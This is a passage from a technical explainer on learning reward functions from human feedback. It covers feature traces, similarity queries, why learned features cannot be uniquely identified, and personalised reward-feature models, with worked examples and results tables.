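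The data only need to cover the feature differences that matter for future choices. Comparing two options with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) gives no information about the first weight, but choosing between them doesn't require any. The confounded data on closeness and tilt would also be enough for an arm whose future trips always change both together. They would no longer be enough if the owner moved the laptop and the arm had to choose between a level route beside it and a tilted route well away from it. A system that can ask questions should ask about such a pair before it has to choose, and Zhu and colleagues suggest picking the pairs whose feature difference the past data cover least.

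Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, use a related measure called connectivity. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is roughly how much the comparisons vary in the direction where they vary least. If half the owner's pairs differ by (−1, −1) and half by (−1, 1), this eigenvalue is 1. If 99% differ by (−1, −1), it is 0.02, and if all of them do, it is 0. The bound on the error is inversely proportional to connectivity, so having too few comparisons of one kind can limit the accuracy of the whole reward.

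They tested this by fixing the internal features of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and training only a linear reward on top. They trained one reward on each of four data sets, using 10,000 comparisons each time, and tested how well all four predicted preferences on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, which cover general instructions. The table includes the margin, which is the typical size of the learned reward differences, because larger differences are easier to rank correctly.

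| Training data | Margin | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two data sets emphasise safety, and their low connectivity helps explain why they did worse than SHP despite larger margins. But four data sets are too few to establish a rule, and performance doesn't always rise with connectivity, since PKU-SafeRLHF has by far the lowest connectivity but slightly outperforms HH-RLHF.

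### What the engineer settles in advance

In the example with 10,000 states, 9,999 independent quantities are unknown without features. With two features, only two are unknown, and the owner's answers determine those. The engineer settled the other 9,997 by choosing the features before the owner answered anything. Bobu and colleagues describe this choice as a truncation of the space of possible rewards, and Mehta and Losey call it a structural bias. The choice removes ambiguity by assumption. If the assumption is right, the reduction in ambiguity is real, but the data are no more informative than before.

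Suppose a second engineer uses speed instead of closeness, and the arm happens to speed up whenever it nears the laptop, so that the two features change by the same amount in every pair. Both engineers fit the same answers and get the same weights, −2 and −3, and neither finds any remaining ambiguity. Then the owner compares two trips that differ only in speed, with A one unit slower. The first engineer's reward predicts an even split, and the second's predicts that the owner picks A 88% of the time. The original answers left the choice between feature sets ambiguous, and neither engineer had looked for ambiguity there.

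Extra comparisons can expose some wrong assumptions. Two weights can fit any two independent choice probabilities, but a third can conflict with them. If the owner picks the trip with difference (2, −1) 60% of the time instead of the predicted 27%, no weights fit all three results. The features, the weighted sum or the assumption about how people choose must then be wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. A spurious feature that tracks the right one throughout the data, as speed did, produces no conflict.

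Features can also make a correct prediction impossible. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which two responses have the same feature value. Any reward computed from that feature must predict an even split between them, but people prefer one of them two-thirds of the time. In this example, adding a second feature lets the reward distinguish the two, but it also exposes a cycle in which people as a group prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A. No single reward can fit all three preferences.

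Equal-length clips left open the choice between −1 and +1 per step. Expressing either reward takes a constant feature, equal to 1 in every state. Leaving that feature out sets its weight to zero, so an engineer can settle the question without noticing. A weight of zero suits an owner who doesn't mind waiting, but not one who wants the coffee soon.

Some ambiguity remains whatever features are chosen, including the scale of the weights. Yao and colleagues divide the reward difference by a noise level in their choice model, and Zhu and colleagues and Dong and colleagues set that level to 1 by convention. Weights of (−4, −6) with a noise level of 2 give the same choice probabilities as (−2, −3) with a noise level of 1. This matters when a system adds up the rewards of two owners, because an owner who cares a great deal but answers carelessly looks the same as one who cares less but answers carefully.

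The weights also depend on the assumed form of the noise. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the same choice frequencies of 88% and 73% give weights of about −2.5 and −3.6, which changes their size and, slightly, their ratio. Features also don't rule out the possibility that the owner tends to pick the worse option. More data doesn't correct for a wrong choice model. When Pukdee and colleagues generated comparisons that no Bradley-Terry model could fit, the predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points when the model was correct.

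## Can people teach features before they teach the reward?

An engineer who picks the right features removes most of the ambiguity about a reward, but no engineer can foresee everything an owner will care about. The owner could teach the robot the missing features. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues developed a way to do this with a robot arm. A person moves the arm to teach one feature at a time, and shows how the features trade off only after the robot has learned them. The first experiments added one taught feature to a reward that already had others. In 2022, Bobu and colleagues extended the method to rewards built entirely from taught features.

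### Why separate features from weights?

Bobu and colleagues use the term "divide and conquer" for their approach, in which the robot learns features first and then the reward. A robot that learns from whole demonstrations must learn what matters and how much it matters at the same time. If it already has a laptop feature and a tilt feature, it only has to learn how to weigh them against each other.

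Good demonstrations also leave out the states that the reward should penalise most. An owner who wants a dry laptop never holds the cup over it in a demonstration, but can start a lesson about the laptop with the cup in that position. A demonstration is evidence about the total reward of a whole path, whereas a lesson about one feature can rank the individual states along it.

This doesn't require hand-written formulas. Each feature is a neural network that takes the state as input and can represent almost any function of it. Only the last step is restrictive, because it combines the features in a weighted sum.

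### Moving the arm from strong to weak

An owner can teach a robot a feature with a feature trace, a sequence of states ordered from where the feature is strongest to where it is weakest. To teach closeness to a laptop, the owner places the robot's hand directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The robot records the states along the way and assumes that the feature never rises from one to the next. To teach tilt, the owner starts with the cup upside down and turns it upright. The owner could instead label each state with a number, such as 0.7 for a hand close to the laptop, but people are unreliable at this, and the network would need a great many labels.

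The owner repeats this from different heights and in different directions. By default, the method assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. Some features have no such path, so the owner can specify other values, such as a start at 30% of the range.

A network φ then learns the feature from pairs of states. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the feature's value in place of the reward:

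P(*s* ranks above *s′*) = exp(φ(*s*)) / (exp(φ(*s*)) + exp(φ(*s′*)))

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

ordering loss = −Σ log P(*s* ranks above *s′*), over all pairs in which *s* comes before *s′* in the same trace

equality loss = −Σ [log P(*s* ranks above *s′*) + log P(*s′* ranks above *s*)], over all pairs of starts and all pairs of ends

total loss = ordering loss + λ × equality loss

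The ordering loss makes the feature's value fall along each trace. The equality loss makes the value similar across all the starts and across all the ends. If two starts have the same value, each probability is 0.5 and the pair adds 1.39 to the equality loss, the minimum possible. If their values differ by 2, the pair adds 2.25.

A trace of *m* states yields *m*(*m* − 1)/2 ordered pairs. In the 2022 experiments, the average trace had 31 states, or 465 pairs. Ten such traces yield 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 equality pairs, 45 of starts and 45 of ends. With so few equality pairs, training could produce different start and end values for different traces. Bobu and colleagues therefore added each equality pair five times and set λ to 10.

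Ten movements of the arm thus produce thousands of training examples, which is the method's main attraction, but the examples aren't independent. Within a trace of 31 states, the 30 comparisons between neighbours imply the other 435. No pair links the middle of one trace with the middle of another, and no pair shows whether the feature should fall quickly or slowly on the way out. If the owner lingers near the laptop, the robot records more states there, and the learned feature will tend to fall more steeply in that region. When the robot adds features together, the wrong steepness can make it trade nearness against tilt at the wrong rate, even if the feature puts the states in the right order.

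### From features to a reward

Feature traces contain no information about weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore classes them as purely supplementary feedback, which is useful only when combined with another kind. In the version that starts from scratch, the owner teaches every feature and then gives a few demonstrations. The robot models the probability of demonstrating a trajectory as proportional to exp(R), where R is the trajectory's total reward. This model extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to all possible trajectories and is the basis of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

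Fitting this model takes a simple repeated step:

new weights = old weights + α × (feature totals of the demonstrations − feature totals of the robot's own best trajectories)

Here α sets the step size. Suppose the laptop feature totals 0.2 in the owner's demonstrations and 1.0 in the trajectories the robot currently considers best. With α at 1, the laptop weight falls by 0.8, and the robot plans again with a lower reward for being near the laptop. The weights stop changing when the totals match, the condition Abbeel and Ng used.

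The other version works while the robot is moving. If the owner pushes the arm and no known feature explains the push, the robot stops and asks for traces of the missing feature. It adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then works out how the earlier push would have bent its planned path. It compares the feature totals of the bent path and the original, and changes the weight of the feature that differs most.

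Bobu and colleagues stress that any method that accepts features, including comparisons between trajectories, could supply the weights. Their experiments used demonstrations and pushes.

### Does a trace single out the right feature?

An expert who knew the algorithm taught six features on a physical arm with seven joints. They were height above the table, tilt of the cup, nearness to the laptop, nearness to a laptop that had moved since training, nearness to a person (which extended three times as far in front of the person as to the side), and a feature whose value was high over either of two objects and somewhat high between them. For each feature, Bobu and colleagues compared the learned values with the true ones in 10,000 states from everywhere the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace.

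Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features. Most of the other learned features were close to the true ones with ten traces, and errors generally shrank with more traces. The feature for two objects was the hardest to learn, and the network learned its general shape but missed the details.

These results still required some of the old feature engineering, because the experimenters chose the network's inputs. The full state had 36 numbers, 27 for positions and 9 for the direction of the hand. Training on all 36 made the features for the person and the moved laptop much worse, because the network learned to rely on numbers that merely happened to change along the traces. For the main results, the experimenters gave the network only the positions or only the directions, whichever suited the feature. An automatic test chose correctly between the two about 85% of the time. When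 the experimenters cut the input for the two-object feature to just the nine coordinates of the hand and the objects, the network also learned the details.

An outside group has since repeated the feature-teaching step. In *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024) taught the table, laptop and person features on a different arm and on a virtual copy seen through a headset. They ran ten trials per feature, with ten traces in each, and the errors were similar on the real and virtual arms. The laptop feature was learned somewhat better in the headset, where a translucent column above the laptop showed the teacher where to begin. The researchers supplied all the traces themselves and did not test whether the features led to better rewards.

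A trace can be ambiguous in the same way as a comparison. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, a cup that didn't matter stood beside a laptop that did. Every trace that led away from the laptop also led away from the cup, so more traces of the same kind could not have helped. None of the four networks tied the feature to the laptop, and all learned high values around the place where both objects had stood.

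The proposed remedy is to keep the robot's motion fixed and have the person move the laptop, so that only the laptop's position can explain the change. With these edits, a network that received the hand's position relative to each object learned a feature close to the true one. The original network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* still failed, and two networks that had to infer the relations between objects penalised too wide an area. The researchers generated all the traces, so it isn't known how well ordinary users would choose edits.

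### How good are the rewards?

Bobu and colleagues compared their method with deep maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a network to compute the reward directly from the state. Both methods fit demonstrations under the same assumption about how people choose them.

In the easier tests, the robot started with cup tilt and one other feature, and the person taught it a missing third. The true reward gave equal weight to the missing feature and the other known one, and no weight to tilt, so both methods also had to learn to ignore tilt. The baseline received the two known features along with the state. Each method had up to ten traces or ten demonstrations, and a demonstration contained about twice as many states as a trace. The experimenters chose demonstrations that covered the missing feature, the other known one and the trade-off between them.

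The reward built on the taught feature was closer to the true reward across the 10,000 test states at every amount of data tested. Its error fell as the person gave more traces, while the baseline's error showed no such trend and varied widely with the choice of demonstrations. The robot also planned 100 trips with each learned reward, and the trips planned with the taught feature scored better under the true reward.

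In the harder tests, the robot started with no features. The table shows the largest amount of data used in each test. The numbers of states are based on average lengths of 31 states per trace and 64 per demonstration.

| What the true reward depends on | Data for the feature-based method | Data for the baseline | States recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations | About 370 against 640 |
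| Table and laptop | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations | About 750 against 1,280 |
| Table, laptop and person | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations | About 1,120 against 1,920 |

When the table was the only feature to learn, the baseline reached a good reward once it had enough demonstrations, and the two methods planned equally good trips. This fits the argument for separation, since a reward with one feature has no trade-off to separate out. With two or three features, the feature-based rewards were closer to the true reward.

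The evidence for better behaviour is weaker. Bobu and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods when they analysed the trips from all three tests. They found one only when they repeated the analysis without the one-feature test, which they decided to do after seeing the first result. The reward errors and the trips measure different things, because a reward can be wrong in many of the 10,000 states without changing the best route between two points.

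### When beginners teach

The expert in these tests knew what a useful trace looks like, so Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people from a university campus, all with technical backgrounds, to see how others would do. Because of the pandemic, the participants used a mouse to drag a simulated arm instead of moving the real one. After practising on a different feature, each gave ten traces for the table, the laptop and the person.

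The features that the 12 participants taught had much smaller errors than untrained networks. The difference between their features and expert features in the same simulator was not statistically significant, but with so few participants, that doesn't show that the two were equally good. Most of the participants' complaints were about the mouse. One wrote, "I know what it wants, but the interface makes it difficult".

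The experimenters then built rewards from the participants' features. When only one feature was missing, these rewards clearly outperformed the baseline, even though the baseline was trained on an expert's demonstrations on the physical arm. When the reward had to be built from scratch, the advantage was not reliable. One likely reason is that in the easier test, half of the reward's weight was on a feature the robot already had exactly right, while in the harder test every feature contained a beginner's errors.

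Bobu and colleagues advise taking the second result "with a grain of salt" because the baseline had better data. That is fair, but the beginners also had two kinds of help. The experimenters told them which features to teach and showed them what each one looked like, whereas a real owner would have to notice that tilt matters before teaching it. Experts also supplied the pushes and demonstrations that set the weights, so no beginner taught a complete reward.

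*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a later review by some of the same researchers, reports that learned features cut the error to a third of the baseline's, but that the two errors were comparable when the features were noisy. It concludes that structure helps only if it is correct, and that better structure always requires more effort from people.

### Better features or better teaching?

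The two methods in these experiments differed both in the form of the reward and in what people told them, so the results don't prove that feature-based rewards generalise better than full-state rewards. The feature-based method received rankings of individual states, feature by feature, from a teacher who knew exactly which features the true reward contained, while the full-state method had to discover those features from finished paths. Giving the baseline more states doesn't make up for this, because 30 traces contain almost 14,000 ordered pairs of states, each ranked on a feature that matters to the reward.

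To isolate the effect of the reward's form, an experiment would have to give both methods the same human input. The baseline's network could learn from the traces as well as the demonstrations, for example, or both methods could learn from demonstrations alone. Bobu and colleagues report one comparison using demonstrations alone. They trained a weighted sum of up to ten random features, each computed by an untrained network, on the same demonstrations as the baseline, and it did consistently worse. A weighted sum has few parameters whatever its features are, so having few parameters can't explain the success of the taught features. The information in the traces must account for much of that success.

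The tests also favoured the weighted sum because the experimenters wrote the true reward as a weighted sum of the features that the person taught. If the owner had cared about the laptop only when the cup was open, the feature-based method would have had the wrong form, and the experiments don't show how much worse it would have performed.

The baseline also learned from demonstrations, which limits what the result shows about preference data. Training on comparisons would have removed one of the baseline's handicaps, because comparisons can include bad states, such as those on a trip straight over the laptop. Other handicaps would remain, since each comparison still combines all the features into one answer about which trip has the higher total reward. The case for separating features from weights therefore partly carries over to comparisons, but the size of the gain does not.

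In the experiments, when the true reward combined several features and the teacher was an expert, ten traces per feature plus a few demonstrations or pushes gave a more accurate reward than ten to thirty demonstrations.

### Which two are most alike?

Feature traces require a person to name a feature and know how to move the robot to vary it. This is easy when the feature is distance from a laptop, but hard when it is something like comfort. *SIRL: Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by asking a person to watch three trajectories and pick the two that are most alike.

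Two trips should seem alike to a person if they agree on everything that matters, even if the arm moves differently, and different if they disagree on even one thing that matters. This judgment should not depend on what the person wants at the moment. An owner wants a full mug kept far from the laptop, but may want an espresso close to it to leave the rest of the table free. In both cases, a trip near the laptop differs from a trip far from it. A preference comparison, by contrast, gives no information about a feature that the current task ignores.

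A network φ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and d(A, B) is the squared distance between the lists for A and B. If the person picks A and B as the most alike and leaves out C, the loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(A, B) − d(B, C) + α, 0)

Suppose the margin α is 1, and the current distances are 0.5 between A and B, 2 between A and C, and 1.2 between B and C. The first term is zero because C is already far enough from A. The second is 0.5 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.3, so training moves B closer to A or further from C until B's distance from C exceeds its distance from A by 1.

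This loss depends only on the distances between lists, which stay the same if we rotate all the lists together. One number therefore needn't stand for the laptop and another for tilt, so an owner can't inspect or adjust them one by one as with taught features. SIRL then trains a second network to compute the reward from these numbers, using ordinary comparisons between trajectories and the Bradley-Terry model. This makes the reward a flexible function of the numbers instead of a weighted sum.

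Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL in a small grid world and on a simulated arm whose trajectories took 2,037 numbers to describe. Simulated people judged similarity by four true features. The rival methods learned their lists of numbers in other ways:

- from preference comparisons, given by one simulated person who weighed all the features equally or by 10 or 50 people with different rewards
- from the trajectories alone, by compressing and reconstructing them
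- not at all, which left a random network

The methods that used human answers all got the same number of questions, from 100 to 1,000. Every method then learned 20 new rewards, each from 10 to 190 comparisons.

With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL predicted new preferences better than every competing method in both settings. The four true features were also easier to recover as weighted sums of the numbers it produced. But with 100 answers on the simulated arm, SIRL without any other pre-training did no better than chance. Unexpectedly, the random network often beat the networks trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that those networks had learned aspects from the preference data that only happened to correlate with the training rewards, and that starting with the wrong features is worse than starting with none.

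This comparison is fairer than the one with feature traces because the methods that learned from people used the same number of questions beforehand, and all methods learned the final rewards from the same kind of data. It shows that the kind of question matters, but it does not test the weighted sum, because all the rewards were networks.

Bobu and colleagues also tested the method with ten real people, most with a technical background. Each participant answered 100 similarity questions about trips that differed in height above the table and distance from the laptop, and the pooled answers were used to train one shared network. Each participant then answered 100 preference comparisons for an assigned situation, such as smoke in the kitchen, which called for keeping the arm high above the table. The shared network was twice as good as a random network at predicting the true features. It also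 predicted participants' preferences significantly better, even for people whose similarity answers it had not used, but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. The study did not include the other rival methods.

Some participants found it hard to weigh the two features against each other. Suppose trip A passes near the laptop with the cup upright, trip B stays far away with the cup upright, and trip C passes near the laptop with the cup tilted. A has the same tilt as B and the same distance from the laptop as C. Whether A is more similar to B or to C depends on which feature matters more, so answering requires the feature weights that the question was meant to leave out.

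Later work has asked similar questions, with mixed results. *What Matters to You?* (2023) works with camera images and defines a robot's visual representation as aligned with a person's when the two lead to the same judgements about which videos are alike. But a representation trained on similarity judgements may not capture what separates success from failure. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) tested one trained on such triplets in a task where robots push blocks into a goal zone. The resulting reward gave fairly high scores to states that made no progress, and robots trained on it performed poorly.

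Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, went back to teaching one feature at a time, but with comparisons instead of traces. A person sees two states and picks the one that better respects a named feature, such as distance from a stove. The answers train a network to adjust that feature to the context, so that distance stops mattering when the stove is off. The loss is much the same as for feature traces. In simulations, learning a reward from the adjusted features took about a tenth as many preference comparisons as the other methods needed to reach the same accuracy. All the methods learned from comparisons and were allowed the same number of questions beforehand, which fills a gap in the earlier evidence. However, the method needs interpretable features to start from, and the true rewards were again weighted sums of the kind it assumes.

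Twelve people also taught the robot how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on the utensil's sharpness. Six wanted roughly the same thing, and the other six described five variations. SIRL's shared network worked for new people in a study where everyone was told which two features mattered. If owners differ in the features themselves, pooling their answers could obscure the differences that a personal reward has to capture.

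## Can features be learned from comparisons alone?

Feature traces and similarity questions require a special kind of answer from people. Ordinary comparisons are easier to collect, and a system can try to learn from them both the features and their weights. The resulting rewards can predict choices well, but the comparisons don't determine which features people's choices depend on. Learned features can help a system adapt to new people if the training data record who gave each answer. So far, the large gains have come mostly from experiments with simulated people.

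### One driver and one extra feature

Katz and colleagues first modelled one driver at a time. Each driver compared 100 pairs of simulated trips, and after each answer the system updated a probability distribution over the weights of the four hand-written features. To choose a question, the system picked two plausible but different sets of weights and showed the best trip it could find for each. The researchers had rejected a method that only maximised the information in each answer, because it produced unrealistic questions, such as a choice between a car that crashes repeatedly and a car that leaves the road and reverses.

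The small neural network that supplied the fifth feature took as inputs the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car. Training adjusted the network and all five weights together to make 70 of the driver's answers more probable under the Bradley-Terry model. The weights changed only once every 20 passes through the data, because the four old weights were already well estimated. Katz and colleagues repeated the training 40 times and kept the five networks that best predicted the other 30 answers.

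Fifteen licensed drivers took part, and each answered 75 more comparisons as a test. The fifth feature improved the predictions for 14 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The hand-written features had already predicted the remaining driver's answers better than anyone else's, so there was probably little left to learn. The fifth feature also made the rewards more personal. With only the four hand-written features, the best trip was almost identical for all but one driver, but adding the fifth made the trips vary. The study did not test a network that replaced the hand-written features, so it does not show whether keeping them helps.

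The learned feature was hard to name. For one driver it was high when the car drove straight, low near the other car and off the road, and highest just to the left of the other car, so it repeated much of what the hand-written features already measured. For some drivers it favoured turning right, and a large weight on the hand-written heading feature cancelled this out. A fifth feature that did not favour turning right, combined with a smaller weight on the heading feature, could have predicted the same choices.

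### Why comparisons can't separate the features

The same thing can happen with any set of learned features. Let φ be the list of features, w the list of weights, and R any invertible matrix, which here means a way of mixing the features that can be undone. Replace the features with Rφ and the weights with (R⁻¹)ᵀw. The reward is then

((R⁻¹)ᵀw) · (Rφ) = wᵀR⁻¹Rφ = w · φ

The two versions assign the same rewards and therefore predict the same choices, so no further comparison can distinguish them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) both give this argument for rewards that share features across people.

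Suppose two owners of the coffee-carrying arm put different weights on closeness to the laptop and tilt of the cup. One system learns those two features, while another learns their sum and their difference (closeness minus tilt).

| | Closeness, tilt | Sum, difference |
|---|---|---|
| First owner's weights | (−2, −3) | (−2.5, 0.5) |
| Second owner's weights | (−4, −1) | (−2.5, −1.5) |
| Features of a trip with closeness 1 and tilt 2 | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
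| First owner's reward for the trip | −8 | −8 |
| Second owner's reward for the trip | −6 | −6 |

In the first system, the owners disagree about both features. In the second, they agree exactly about one feature and disagree about the other. The two systems make identical predictions, but reading their weights would lead to different conclusions about what the owners have in common.

This ambiguity is harmless if the reward is only used to predict choices or pick trips, but it matters if someone wants to inspect or edit the features. For example, setting the first owner's second weight to zero makes the first system ignore tilt, but it makes the second system penalise tilt and closeness equally. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a learned feature's measured similarity to a concept such as fluency can take any value, depending on the mix. They therefore report only quantities that mixing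 can't change, such as each person's complete reward.

One person's comparisons reveal even less about the features. A single feature equal to the person's whole reward, with a weight of 1, fits the comparisons as well as any longer list of features. This may be why Katz and colleagues found that a second learned feature added little.

### What raters, sparsity and labels add

More raters help if their weights differ. If everyone minded tilt 1.5 times as much as closeness, one merged feature would explain all their answers, but it would fail for a new owner who cared only about the laptop. The two owners in the table have different ratios, so their rewards can be combined to represent a new owner with any weights on closeness and tilt. Even a thousand more owners wouldn't show whether the features are closeness and tilt or their sum and difference.

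Sparsity can determine which features to use under some conditions. A set of weights is sparse if many of them are zero. Suppose one owner cares only about closeness to the laptop, with weights (−2, 0), and another only about tilt, with weights (0, −3). If the features were instead the sum and difference of closeness and tilt, the owners' weights would be (−1, −1) and (−1.5, 1.5). A penalty on non-zero weights would therefore favour closeness and tilt. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) proves that this kind of penalty can separate mixed features when a system learns many related tasks. Its experiments involved predicting numbers from images of simple shapes, not learning from preferences.

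The penalty can also produce the wrong features. For the two owners in the table, who care about both closeness and tilt, the sparsest solution makes each owner's whole reward a feature, so each owner has one weight of 1 and one of 0. Separating closeness from tilt requires data from people who care about different small subsets of the features, which real people may not do.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, tested sparsity in reward models for language. Their model contains several linear rewards, called experts, and a router that weights them according to the prompt. They added penalties for spreading the weight over many experts on one prompt, for using some experts much more than others overall, and for experts that give similar judgements. They trained five experts on questions from four broad areas, such as cooking and fiction, without giving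 the model each question's area.

For each expert, they took the 50 prompts that relied on it most and checked how many came from its main area. The share was 61% without the penalties and 85% with them, while accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. The penalties also made the experts easier to recombine. In a separate test on seven kinds of preference, such as humour, adjusting the router with 50 comparisons raised accuracy by 25.8 points, to 72.1%. The same architecture without the penalties gained 9.6 points, because its experts behaved almost identically and reweighting them changed little.

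These experts specialise in kinds of prompt, such as cooking questions or competition mathematics, whereas a feature like politeness is a quality of the answer. The penalties divided the data more tidily, but not necessarily by what people value.

Labels give each feature a meaning directly. If a system trains one feature to predict people's ratings of how polite answers are, it can't replace that feature with a mixture of politeness and length. But labels cost more to collect and cover only the attributes someone thought to list. Wang and colleagues also tested ArmoRM, a reward model with experts trained on labelled attributes. It gained only 0.6 points from the same 50 comparisons, and its accuracy on preferences for humour stayed at 14%, possibly because its attributes don't include what those preferences depend on.

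### Shared features and personal weights

A system that only needs to predict people's choices doesn't need to separate the features from one another. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, takes this approach. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a system with a single reward for everyone can do no better than give the first answer and disappoint almost half of them, while a system whose reward depends on the person could satisfy everyone.

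Their reward-feature model gives person *h* the reward

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

where *x* is the prompt and *y* the response. A neural network computes the features φ, which everyone shares, and each person has their own weights w_h. The training data need only one addition to ordinary comparisons, an anonymous label for the rater who gave each answer. Training then fits the network and all the raters' weights together.

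For a new user, the system freezes the network and learns only the weights, just as it would with hand-written features. Learning the weights this way is logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no answer from a list of numbers. Its error has no false low points where the fit could get stuck, whereas learning the features and weights together can give different results from different starting points. A network with two billion parameters may produce only 32 features, so a new user's answers need to determine only 32 weights.

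### Why more answers can't replace more raters

Barreto and colleagues also studied how many raters the training data need. They bound the gap between a model's average error on its training data and its average error over the whole population. Suppose *m* randomly chosen raters each answer *n* comparisons, and the error is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

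(1 / 3*m*) × [*g* + √(*g*² + 18*gm*(*W*/*n* + *B*))], where *g* = ln(2/δ)

*W* is the average variance of the error among one person's comparisons, and *B* is the variance in average error between people. Collecting more answers from each rater shrinks *W*/*n* but does not change *B*. With a fixed number of raters, the bound therefore never falls to zero, because the raters may differ from the rest of the population however accurately the system learns their preferences.

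The table shows the bound for *W* = 0.1, *B* = 0.02 and 95% confidence. These variances are illustrative, not measurements.

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Total comparisons | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 0.085 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 0.074 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 0.041 |
| 600 | 10 | 6,000 | 0.021 |

Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons from the same 60 raters barely lowers the bound. Spreading the original 600 comparisons over 600 raters halves it. For any fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a newly sampled rater.

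In practice, a data set still needs several answers from each rater as well as many raters, because 32 personal weights can't be worked out from one answer. The bound limits the gap between two errors, both of which could be large, and it applies to a model chosen before seeing the data. Barreto and colleagues prove a second bound for a model selected by training, which adds a term for the variety of models that training could have selected. They offer the result as a guide to the trade-off between more raters and more answers per rater.

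### Thirteen hidden features

To test the design, Barreto and colleagues replaced the original preferences in UltraFeedback (60,829 training examples and 985 test examples) with those of simulated raters. They wrote 13 features that a program can calculate exactly, including the length of the response, its share of adverbs, its share of vowels and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater either liked or disliked each feature, with a weight of +1 or −1, which allows 8,192 different raters. A rater always chose the response with the higher weighted total.

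The reward-feature model learned 32 features from the comparisons of 60 raters, without access to the 13 features. It started from Gemma 1.1 2B, a language model with two billion parameters. After training, the researchers froze the 32 features and tested the model on 500 new users. The table shows its accuracy when each new user had answered ten comparisons.

| Method | Accuracy for new users |
|---|---|
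| One shared reward for everyone | 62.6% |
| Personal weights on features learned without rater labels | 62.9% |
| Reward-feature model with 32 features | 70.5% |

The middle row tests whether telling raters apart during training matters. Barreto and colleagues took the last layer of features from the shared reward and fitted new weights for each user. This barely helped, and they conclude that features learned without distinguishing people can't capture how people differ.

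This is probably because of how the raters were simulated. Each had a 70% chance of liking each feature, so the average weight was about 0.4 on all 13. A shared reward can therefore do well by learning little more than the sum of the features. Modeling someone who likes long answers but dislikes adverbs requires separating those two features, and training a network on the average does little to encourage that.

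The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the shared reward's last layer had 1,024 features, so ten answers had to determine 1,024 weights instead of 32. This may explain some of the difference.

Ten answers were close to the minimum for useful personalisation. The reward-feature model was 55% accurate with one answer and 59% with five, compared with 62.6% for the shared reward. Its accuracy rose to about 77% with 30 answers and 79% with 90. More training raters also improved the predictions for new users, as the theory suggests. When people's tastes became more varied, the shared reward got much worse, but the reward-feature model hardly got worse if it had at least 32 features.

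The model also beat the language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which were prompted with ten of the user's earlier choices and had to predict the next one. Both did no better than chance. Barreto and colleagues suspect that they ignored the examples and relied on their own judgement of quality, which has little to do with vowels or adverbs. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model would infer someone's tastes from a prompt.

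The simulated people suited the method unusually well because their rewards were exact weighted sums and they never made mistakes. In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of people, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for a second data set. They trained on all but one of these models and used 50 comparisons to adapt to the one left out. In most cases, the reward-feature model matched or beat both the shared reward and the personal weights on its features. Real human preferences had shaped the existing reward models, but each represents an average over many people. The researchers also removed the examples on which two or fewer reward models disagreed with the majority, which left the cases where personalisation can help most.

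### LoRe and PReF

Two other groups proposed nearly the same design at about the same time. Shenfeld and colleagues call their version PReF. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes the design as a low-rank reward. The rewards form a table with one row for each person and one column for each response, and the table has low rank if every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. Those shared rows are the features, and the system can estimate them even though each person has judged only a tiny share of the responses.

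| | Barreto and colleagues | Bose and colleagues | Shenfeld and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the features | A 2-billion-parameter language model, trained throughout | A linear layer on the frozen output of an existing reward model | A 0.5-billion-parameter language model with a linear layer |
| Personal weights | Any sign | Zero or more, adding up to 1 | Any sign, with a penalty on size |
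| Questions for a new user | Random | Random | Chosen to reduce uncertainty |

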